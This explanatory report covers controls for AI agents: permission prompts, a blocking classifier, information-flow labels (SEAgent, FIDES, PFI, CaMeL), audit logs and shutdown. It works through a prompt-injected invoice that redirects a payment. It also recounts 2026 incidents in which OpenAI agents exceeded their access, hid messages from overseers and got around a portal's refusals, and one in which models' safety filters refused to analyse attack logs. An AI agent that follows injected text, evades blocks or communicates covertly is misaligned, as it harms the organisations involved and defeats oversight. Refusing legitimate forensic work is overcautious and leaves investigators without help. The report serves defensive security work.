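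Past approvals are a poor guide to what users want. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A system that stopped asking after ten approvals might permanently allow actions that users had approved out of fatigue.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because the proposed work was wrong rather than unsafe, so the figures don't prove that plans are a better security check. But a plan shows the purpose of an action, which a single command often doesn't.

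### Replacing some prompts with a model

Anthropic's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that judges whether to block each action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic hides the results for much the same reason as Progent does in its first update step. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions return to the user.

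In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it caught 83%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

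A classifier may well be safer than a user who approves everything, but it does not replace careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves. If Progent used a classifier to approve permission expansions, monotonic confinement would still hold formally, but an attacker could obtain a new permission by deceiving the classifier alone.

### Fewer questions for Maya

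Maya's company can avoid many approval prompts by deciding common cases in advance. Progent lets it automatically approve expansions for chosen tools, which would suit reading the purchase order. But the order number comes from the PDF, and an attacker could put another supplier's order there. The company should therefore approve the read automatically only if its own records link order 812 to Arden, and only for this task.

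It should refuse the other two requests without asking Maya, because she can't assign the role or tell from a prompt who owns the new account.

Maya still has to decide on the payment and on unusual expansions of access that no rule covers. For these decisions, a prompt such as "Allow the assistant to read all Arden's contracts until 10:15?" is more useful than a tool name and a list of arguments, because she can see what she would be allowing and for how long.

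## Following data and requests across steps and agents

Suppose the company lets Maya's assistant read a list of every supplier's prices and email Arden about invoice 4417. Text in the PDF asks the assistant to send Arden the price list "for reconciliation". A control that checks one call at a time will let the assistant read the list and then email it to Arden, which gives Arden its competitors' prices. As Zhou and Zhang point out, permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it.

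To stop the email, the company needs to know where the email's contents came from. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling data and copying the labels to anything derived from that data.

### How labels spread

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use both in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. When an agent derives new data z from x and y, z takes the combined restrictions of both:

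ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

For integrity, this means that anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers, in which case only people in both sets may read the result. If Maya, Priya and Arden may read the invoice, but only Maya and Priya may read the price list, the permitted readers of a text based on both are

{Maya, Priya, Arden} ∩ {Maya, Priya} = {Maya, Priya}.

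FIDES would block an email containing this text to Arden, because every recipient must be a permitted reader.

In ordinary software, developers can trace which inputs a value depends on. This is much harder for a language model, so FIDES labels the model's output as if it depended on everything in the model's context. Once the assistant has read the price list, even a short note to Arden confirming the invoice number counts as confidential.

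A separate integrity rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality rule alone would let injected text make the assistant email the price list to Priya, because she is a permitted reader.

Labels don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant reads a confidential credit report and contacts the supplier only when the rating is poor, the contact reveals that the rating is poor. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require forbidding almost any call visible to outsiders after the agent had read something confidential.

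### SEAgent's graph of the invoice task

SEAgent, the defence proposed by Ji and colleagues, labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual pieces of data. It then follows the paths that information takes between them. At the start of each round, which begins with a user's request, it creates a graph and adds an arrow for every message, tool call and result:

| Event | New arrow |
|---|---|
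| Maya asks for the payment | Maya → assistant |
| The assistant asks the document agent to read the PDF | Assistant → document agent |
| The document agent calls the PDF reader | Document agent → PDF reader |
| The PDF reader returns the text | PDF reader → document agent |
| The document agent reports the amount and the new account | Document agent → assistant |
| The assistant requests a payment | Assistant → payment tool |

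When an agent retrieves text from a database, SEAgent adds an arrow from the database to the agent in a graph. The graph also has a separate point for each tool call and stores the call's arguments. Before a tool call, such as a payment, runs, SEAgent adds the last arrow and then checks its rules.

The rules refer to five labels:

| Label | Applies to | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
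| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Integrity | Tool results, agents, databases | Trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy | Tool results, databases | General, personal |

### Applying a rule to the payment

Each rule has a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path and a condition. One of the four rules in the tests is meant to stop unverified agents from using sensitive tools, including through other agents:

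```
Goal  deny
Path  agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule  A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity!="LOW"
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any point in the graph. In the invoice case, A is the document agent, a third-party agent that the company installed and labelled "unfiltered". B is the payment tool, which has high sensitivity because it can cause a financial loss. The path from the document agent through the assistant to the payment tool matches the rule, so SEAgent blocks the payment and alerts Maya.

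But SEAgent would also block a payment to Arden's real account, because the rule doesn't check the account number. Conditions can also compare a call's arguments with a text pattern, so the company could add a narrower rule that allows the path when the payee is Arden's registered account.

This exception works because SEAgent applies the first rule that matches, and it checks rules with fewer wildcards and more precisely defined points before more general ones. A narrow permission can therefore override a general prohibition, whereas in the company's invoice policy prohibitions always take precedence.

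When a rule's goal is "ask", the user can refuse, allow the action for this round or always allow the pattern, which creates a permanent rule for that exact path. Ji and colleagues don't say whether the new rule also records the arguments. If it doesn't, Maya could choose "always" for a genuine payment and also allow a later payment to a thief along the same path.

The wildcard may also match less than the researchers intended. They describe it as covering indirect routes, but their printed algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of points, so the rule would miss a payment that the document agent made directly or one that passed through two other agents. A company should test both cases before relying on the rule.

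### Carrying labels between rounds

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context at the end of each round. If it kept both, a web search in one round could make an unrelated request for a photo in a later round look like the result of an attack. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction from a search result could remain in the agent's context and lead it to grant location access on the next request, and the new graph would not show where the instruction came from.

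Later requests may depend on earlier results, so a component called SEMemory stores every user query, tool result and retrieved passage together with its origin. When a new request arrives, a language model selects relevant entries by number. SEAgent copies them into the agent's context and adds arrows to the graph from each entry's origin. The model can't rewrite the entries, so text that came from an unfiltered tool remains linked to that tool.

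SEMemory's formal definition allows users, tools and databases as origins, but not other agents, so it is unclear how the assistant could later recall the document agent's report with the right label.

Labels can also get lost when an agent copies text. Suppose the assistant saves the thief's account number in a note, and the company has labelled the note-reading tool "trusted". When the assistant later reads the note, the number appears to come from a trusted source. FIDES reduces this risk by labelling the stored data whenever a tool writes it.

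SEMemory also keeps each user's history separate. Ji and colleagues rely on this to stop one user's text from affecting another user's requests, and they didn't test that kind of attack further. Separate histories would not stop the colleague at Maya's open laptop.

### What SEAgent's tests measured

No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 39.1% for an undefended agent and 0.8% for IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool. SEAgent's rules forbid most sensitive actions that follow from an unfiltered source, which helps explain its result. Ji and colleagues used other benchmarks to measure how much legitimate work these rules also block.

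One benchmark was API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks. The researchers rewrote each conversation as a single request and ran SEAgent without its memory. Accuracy is the share of tool calls and arguments that matched the expected ones. A false positive is a harmless task flagged as an attack.

| Measure | Tools per task | Undefended | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
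| | 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| | 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| False positives | 1 | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| | 2 | – | 18.3% | 0% |
| | 3 or more | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Time per task | 1 | 10.8 s | 22.0 s | 9.0 s |
| | 2 | 10.4 s | 34.1 s | 11.2 s |
| | 3 or more | 15.5 s | 64.4 s | 12.8 s |

SEAgent had only two false positives. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia "trusted" to prevent such false positives. But almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let planted instructions through.

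SEMemory had larger drawbacks. In a second API-Bank test with it turned on, average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the undefended agent. On tasks with two tools, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. Tasks with one or two tools took about three times as long, and token use rose by about a third. The researchers attribute much of this overhead to the short conversations, which gave SEMemory little to save. They did not report false positives for this test.

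The AWS benchmark has longer conversations and several agents. SEAgent achieved 74.2% of the goals in the travel tasks and 63.1% in the mortgage tasks, compared with 72.0% and 52.5% for a system without defences. It used 32% fewer tokens for travel and 39% fewer for mortgages, though users had to send slightly more messages. Rule checks took less than 0.01 seconds on average. But because a language model simulated the tools, Ji and colleagues skipped labelling and enforcement. The results therefore mostly show the effect of the memory and do not measure how often the rules would interrupt real work.

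### Wrong labels and missing rules

SEAgent's protection depends on correct labels. For its tests, a language model proposed labels and people corrected them. To check this method, the researchers compared the model's labels for 80 tools with labels assigned by people. Agreement (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. The low rating would exempt the tool from three of the four rules.

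SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a correct label helps only if a rule uses it. Suppose the company had built the document agent itself and labelled it "trusted". SEAgent would then let the assistant pay the thief, because the rule applied above would no longer match the payment. Nor would the rule against injected tool results, because it covers only external tools and the PDF reader opens a local file.

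The rule for email has similar gaps. It covers sensitive personal data, such as health records and passwords, but not commercial secrets, such as a supplier price list. It also applies only to the email tool, so an agent could post the same personal data in a chat channel unless another rule prevented it.

Allowing actions that match no rule makes SEAgent easier to install and reduces false alarms, since nobody has to list every legitimate path. But it is a poor default for payments, so the company could use SEAgent to catch suspicious paths and still require each payment to match a rule that specifically permits it.

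### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

SEAgent lets its agents read the malicious invoice and tries to stop what they do next. Three other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) split an agent in two. A trusted agent has the user's permissions but sees untrusted data only as an identifier, such as "#DATA0". An untrusted agent can read the data but has few permissions or none. For invoice 4417, the trusted agent could put the identifier for the account number in the payment call, and ordinary software would replace it with the real number.

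Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) alerts the user before untrusted data enters a privileged call, showing the data, its source and its intended use. It shows a different alert if the trusted agent tries to follow instructions found in the data. Both alerts depend on the identifiers and data types, so an attacker can't suppress the alerts with persuasive wording.

On AgentDojo, PFI raised the share of tasks completed securely from 27.8% to 55.7%, and no attacks succeeded. Its main drawback is that it interrupts the user. By default, PFI treats all tool results as untrusted and all tools as privileged, which Kim and colleagues say would lead to frequent alerts. Even an answer to the user triggers an alert if it includes untrusted data. For the invoice, the alert would at least show Maya that the account number came from the PDF.

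CaMeL goes further by fixing the whole plan before any outside text arrives. The planning model writes the plan as code, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at every tool call. Christodorescu and colleagues note that developers can analyse such a plan with standard security methods if it is clear what each tool does.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), an analysis from the company SentinelAI, reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Tallam and Miller say CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls and needs a policy function for each tool, and that these functions become hard to maintain across hundreds of tools. They also say that by default it rejects any call whose arguments contain untrusted data. But in Ji and colleagues' smart-lock test, an attacker's ID from a message reached the door tool, so the protection evidently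 depends on which policies are in force.

FIDES is more flexible because its planner can decide what to do next after each tool call. If a result is less trustworthy than the planner's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading it. The planner can also read the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks most consequential calls.

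Costa and colleagues reviewed AgentDojo's attack results by hand and counted 152 real successes against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on.

| Design | How it limits untrusted text | Response to a risky call | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Follows paths between labelled tools, agents and databases | Denies it, or asks if the rule says so | Misses paths that no rule covers |
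| PFI | Gives the planner identifiers instead of the text | Asks the user | Frequent alerts under default settings |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading the text | Checks the origin of the arguments | Cannot change the plan; more model calls |
| FIDES | Hides the text in variables and labels the context | Blocks it | Loses tasks that depend on untrusted text |

### When labels stop useful work

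If one untrusted document makes everything afterwards untrusted, an agent may soon be unable to do anything useful. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo by adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent that used GPT-4o:

| Version | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
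| FIDES, labels enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent lost more than half of its completed banking tasks and over three quarters of its Slack tasks. Travel was an exception, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as they disclosed nothing confidential.

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost work, but FIDES blocked many banking tasks by design because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

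One reply to the objection is constrained extraction. An isolated model without tools reads the untrusted text and returns only a value of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives the planner one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction like "pay this account instead". FIDES includes the type in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer but reject free text from the same source.

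Even a one-bit answer can still cause harm if a sensitive decision depends on it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release. A false "yes" would disclose the draft, so the source also needs the authority to answer that question. Costa and colleagues didn't include constrained output in their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed it, so the results don't show how well it works.

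Another option is endorsement, in which an authorized person marks untrusted data as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds this to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Prudentia also gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a plan that needs no approval.

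With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential call. With o4-mini, overall completion rates were similar (73.2% for Prudentia and 75.7% for FIDES), but Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

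Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, so their results measure how many questions the system asks but not how well people answer them. Fewer questions may reduce approval fatigue, but a mistaken endorsement does more harm than a mistaken approval of one call. If Maya endorsed the whole PDF, the system would trust both the thief's account number and the request for an administrator role.

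The company can also have users confirm individual calls, as PFI does, and limit this to actions with serious consequences. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read open data after a basic check, asking for a light confirmation before changes within the user's own environment, and requiring multi-factor approval for payments and outgoing email. For confidential data, Kolluri and colleagues also prefer approving each call over granting a general release, because whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the recipient and the situation.

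For invoice 4417, the assistant can avoid most of these questions. Maya's request gives the amount, and the supplier register gives Arden's account number. The assistant could leave the PDF in a variable and have an isolated model check only whether the invoice total is £1,840. Even if text in the PDF made that model wrongly answer "yes", the assistant would still pay £1,840 to Arden's registered account.

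## Detecting escalation attempts and responding to them

Some leaks, such as a supplier price list posted in a chat channel, will get past the rules. Maya's company then has to notice the post in its records, work out which agent made it and why, and revoke that agent's access before it does more damage.

### What to record

The records should let an investigator reconstruct an action from the request to its result. For the payment to Arden, they might include:

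| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maya, and the session she signed in with | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Agent instance | Invoice assistant, certificate serial number, model version, configuration hash | Which running copy acted? |
| Delegation chain | The grant from Maya to the assistant, and any agents in between | How did the right to pay reach this agent? |
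| Arguments | £1,840, the account number, invoice 4417 | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Policy version | Invoice policy 12, rule A2 | Did the rules in force at the time permit it? |
| Decision | Allowed, with Maya's signed approval | Did the call pass the check or go round it? |
| Effect | The bank's reference and the amount that left the account | Did the payment happen, and how many times? |

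Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, also record the source of each argument. This would show whether the account number came from the supplier register or the PDF. Refused calls need records too, much like the entries in AIRGuard's action ledger.

Podala Narasimha proposes linking the user's request, the model calls, the tool calls, the resulting changes and any approval in a single trace. Without a shared trace number, an investigator has to match records by time, which is unreliable when the assistant is handling thirty invoices at once.

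Logs need separate fields for the user and the agent, so that access like John's in Wing Security's story does not appear under the agent's name alone. Errico treats the human user, the service account and the agent's session as distinct layers of identity. When an agent acts for a user, Kubernetes can apply the user's permissions and record both identities in its audit log.

The enforcement point should write the records, because a diverted agent could leave things out. Errico's specification calls for tamper-evident receipts that bind each action to its context, decision and outcome. One common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its records. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function, the logging service stores

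hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

with each record. Changing an old record then changes every later hash. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the agents cannot reach. The chain does nothing about actions that never reached the log.

Logs can also become a security problem, so they should leave out access tokens and full copies of confidential documents. For invoice 4417, a reference to the PDF and a hash of its contents would be enough, as long as the company keeps the file.

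### Refused calls and requests for wider permissions

If text in the PDF leads the assistant to request an administrator role, rule F1 blocks the request, and that block is probably the earliest clear sign that something is wrong with the invoice. A request for a wider grant can also be a sign, though the assistant's request to read purchase order 812 was reasonable.

Most refusals are harmless. Agents get arguments wrong, and Progent prompts a blocked agent to try other tools. The agent's next action is often more informative than the refusal. The control has worked if the agent reports the problem to Maya, but someone should review the case if the agent then reaches the same resource by another route.

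*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, each with a short list of outside addresses it may contact. The network blocks and logs any other connection, so a failed attempt to send patient data elsewhere still leaves evidence.

Monitoring refused requests cannot detect misuse of permissions that are too broad. If an agent uses its own access to the personnel database to show an employee everyone's salary, it triggers no refusal. A company that gives its agents broad access will see few refusals and may mistake this for a sign of good security.

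### Forbidden sequences

Some detectors look for actions that are harmless separately but not together, like reading the price list and then emailing Arden. A rule for this case might raise an alert if the same task contains a read of confidential data at time s and a message to an outsider at time t, where

s < t,

and nobody has approved the disclosure.

SEAgent and FIDES try to stop such flows during a task. A detector that works from logs can search a longer period. For example, it could connect a price list the assistant saved in a note on Monday with an email that quoted the note on Thursday.

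This kind of rule can find only sequences that someone has described, and only if the records link the steps. Two agents that share a task but not a trace number could split the sequence between them without triggering the rule. The rule will also flag an innocent email to Arden about a delivery if the assistant read the price list earlier in the same task. Comparing the email with the list would remove many of these false alarms, but might miss an agent that rewords or encodes the prices.

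### Departures from an agent's baseline

A detector can also compare an agent with its own past behaviour. Let x be the number of files that the assistant opens for an invoice, μ its usual average and σ the standard deviation. The score

z = (x − μ)/σ

shows how unusual the current number is. If the assistant normally opens three files, with a standard deviation of one, opening thirteen gives z = 10. Nobody had to predict that the assistant would read Arden's old invoices.

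But paying £1,840 to a thief would look normal on this measure, and on most others, because the assistant makes payments of that size every day. Legitimate changes can also look suspicious. A new model version may open more files, and the end of the financial year may bring unusual payments. A new agent has no past behaviour to compare against.

The baseline may also include behaviour that should have raised concern. In the weeks before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other messages on a server meant for software packages, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The messages began in May, so a baseline learned in June could have treated them as normal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring how often an agent acts outside its role, which would compare its actions with its assigned work rather than its past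 behaviour.

The same idea works for permissions and settings. In Maiti's deployment, an audit agent scans the other agents for exposed credentials, changed permissions and inconsistent configurations. It produced four high-severity findings over 90 days. The company's checks found twelve API keys in one agent's shell settings, and a credentials file on another machine that any program there could read. However, the audit agent can connect to every machine in the fleet, so an attacker would gain a lot by taking it over. Maiti runs a security company and is reporting on a system he designed.

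### Events on the machine

Sensors in the operating system can detect actions that never pass through the tool gateway. Podala Narasimha mentions Tetragon and Falco, which use small programs in the kernel to watch what software does. If the document-reading agent starts a command shell while reading an invoice, the sensor can report this even if the agent's own framework does not.

Like other operating-system checks, these sensors cannot distinguish a payment to a thief from a legitimate one. Errico similarly criticizes general security monitoring for recording an API call but not that an agent is emailing customer data after reading a database. The sensors also cannot observe what happens on another company's servers.

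An attacker who controls the machine may try to disable the sensor or falsify its reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets inside the company, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. Those credentials belong where the monitored systems cannot reach them.

### Tracing a claim of authority

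An alert may show that someone assigned Maya an administrator role but not why. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose an audit graph, Agent-BOM, to answer such questions. It links lasting components, such as models, tools and stored memory, to the events of a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Points and arrows in the graph can carry security details, such as where a piece of text came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

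The researchers' rule for identity and privilege abuse starts from a claim of authority. Suppose that the document-reading agent passed on the PDF's request for the administrator role, and that an agent managing the supplier register then assigned the role to Maya's account. The audit would work like this:

1. Find the entry point, a step in an agent's reasoning that contains an unverified claim to more authority or a plan to skip confirmation. Here, the register agent reasons that "Maya's account needs the administrator role for this invoice".
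2. Trace the claim backward. It came from a message by the document-reading agent, which got it from the PDF. No administrator appears anywhere on this path.
3. Trace the claim forward. It led to a decision, then to a tool call, and the register now lists Maya's account as an administrator.
4. Apply the conditions. The rule reports abuse if the claim is unverified, its source is invalid and the resulting action exceeds the agent's permitted scope.

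If v is the entry point, the rule amounts to

abuse(v) = claim(v) ∧ invalid source(v) ∧ excessive action(v).

If the backward trace had led to an administrator's signed approval, the second condition would fail and the role change would be legitimate.

If F1 had refused the role change, the third condition would not have been met and the rule would have reported nothing, even though someone had planted the request in an invoice. The company should therefore use only the first two conditions to report attempts.

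The rule can also miss an agent that uses excessive access without claiming any right to it. A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable account of why it acted. The researchers' rule for tool misuse avoids part of this problem by starting from the tool call and tracing backward.

### What the audit-graph evaluation covered

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a plugin for the agent framework OpenClaw and ran it with GPT-5. They reproduced published attacks in four combined scenarios, which together covered ten risk categories listed by the security organisation OWASP.

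One scenario tested the privilege rule. A malicious agent had instructions to send emails without the user's confirmation, and passed them to a second agent. The second agent mistook them for a user preference and stored them in its long-term memory. When a user later asked it to send an email, it did so without asking for confirmation. The early stages of the audit traced the poisoned memory to the malicious agent's message and instructions. A later stage started from the second agent's reasoning and traced the instruction back to that memory and forward to the email.

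The researchers report reconstructing the attack chain in all four scenarios, which shows that the graph can represent these attacks when the right evidence is available. They do not report a detection rate or a false positive rate, and the scenarios lack the large set of harmless runs needed to calculate the latter. They also chose the attacks and wrote the rules, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

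The method depends on complete records and rules that describe the problem correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and assume attackers cannot tamper with the system that collects the evidence. OpenAI's exposed sensor credentials are a reason to check that assumption. A company also has to keep logs for as long as its agents keep memories. If the assistant acts on a note from March but the company deletes logs after 30 days, the backward trace will stop at the note.

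### Why most alerts are false

A detector that is right almost all the time can still produce mostly false alerts if real attempts are rare. Suppose that a company's agents make N calls a day, of which A are real escalation attempts. If d is the share of attempts that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dA / [dA + f(N − A)].

Take a hypothetical company with 1,000,000 calls a day, 20 real attempts, 95% detection and a false positive rate of 0.5%:

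| | All calls | Privileged calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls examined | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Real attempts among them | 20 | 20 |
| True alerts | 19 | 19 |
| False alerts | About 5,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% | 16% |
| Time to review them at 10 minutes each | About 837 hours | About 20 hours |

Checking all 1,000,000 calls would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. Three people could do the work if the company examined only the 20,000 privileged calls, such as payments and role changes. To get the same result while examining every call, the company would need a detector with a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

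This works only if all 20 attempts are among the privileged calls. If five are among ordinary reads, perhaps because the company labelled the price list as an ordinary file, the detector will catch about 14 attempts instead of 19. Privileged calls may also have a higher false positive rate because they look more like attacks. A 2% rate would produce about 400 false alerts, still far fewer than 5,000.

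Reviewers can save more time by grouping alerts from the same task. If a broken tool causes the same refusal 300 times, one person can deal with all of them together. Grouping also helps with real attacks, which often involve many calls. If a detector had an independent 95% chance of catching each of three calls, it would miss all three in only about one in 8,000 attacks. But the calls may share whatever feature the detector overlooks, so it could miss all three much more often.

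### How long two incidents went unnoticed

Two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long detection can take outside a benchmark. The figures in brackets give the number of days since the agents gained access, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the access | 20 July (9) | By 12 August (54) |
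| OpenAI notifies the organisation | 20 July (9) | 10 September (83) |
| The organisation closes the way in | 13 July (2) | 15 September (88) |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays Hugging Face's timeline, in which the daily totals add up to 17,613 actions by the agents. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected.

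OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in its research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of the credentials, so OpenAI realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

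OpenAI had several earlier chances to act:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to a security evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but resumed security evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

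The tool raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion. A more sensitive detector would not have helped if staff had again decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of models that monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and added more sensors and tripwires. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams it pages cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate when it already knew the attack in detail.

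Analysing the records caused another delay. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attempt. A company that plans to investigate with a language model should check beforehand that the model will process attack records.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the government did not detect the access. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to files on a public portal for Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. An alert for repeated refusals followed by success might have detected the access, if the portal recorded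 enough detail.

OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old agent runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. Government documents reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August.

OpenAI took about four more weeks to tell the government, which it did by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

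The harm appears to have been limited. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the information it did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the access.

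### Shutting an agent down

Maya's company should decide how to stop the assistant before it has to. If a thief's account number appears in a payment request, the response could follow this order:

1. Suspend the assistant by blocking its calls at the gateway and the payment service, and cut its other network connections.
2. Revoke its identity. Remove its registration so that it cannot renew its certificate, make services reject the current certificate, and cancel its tokens and grants.
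3. Hold its queued payments and scheduled jobs.
4. Copy its logs, context and memory to storage that it cannot change.
5. Find the sub-agents, accounts and credentials that still have access because of it.

The block has to work without the agent's cooperation. A diverted agent may carry on after a chat message tells it to stop, because the model interprets that message as it does any other text. Cancelling the agent's access tokens is not enough either, because some services accept cancelled tokens until they expire.

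The company needs to hold the payment queue as well as stop the assistant, because the bank's Friday run will go ahead even if the assistant is not running. If the assistant queued forty payments this week, staff should check each payee against the register and release the payments to genuine suppliers, so that they do not have to wait for the whole investigation to finish.

Staff should pause the assistant's process without deleting it, and copy its memory before anyone restarts or rebuilds the machine. Otherwise, they may lose the text that diverted the assistant. OpenAI found its link to Hugging Face in preserved files. But if copying would take an hour, the company should block the assistant first, even though some evidence may disappear.

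### Finding access that remains

The delegation graph shows which agents received authority from the assistant, directly or through other agents. The company should suspend all of them, including the document-reading agent, even if some also hold valid grants from Priya. An agent can resume Priya's work once someone has checked that it is safe.

A problem can spread in ways that grants do not show. An agent that received only a message from the assistant might have stored the thief's account number in its memory. The audit graph helps because it can follow messages and stored notes as well as permissions.

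Investigators also have to look for anything the agent created or copied while it had access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents had regained administrator access with signing keys left over from earlier activity. Revoking credentials does not help for long if an attacker can sign new ones, so the company also has to replace an exposed signing key.

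A single search may not find everything that needs to be shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the affected family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since found. Maya's company should compare its list of suspended agents with live network traffic and recent sign-ins, then repeat the check a few days later.

### Who may stop the agent, and when it may restart

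The person on call needs the authority to suspend an agent without first proving that an attack is under way. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a pause is the expected response if doubt continues. That is reasonable for payments, since Arden can wait half an hour for its money, but the rule is too slow to be the only protection because an agent can make thousands of calls in that time.

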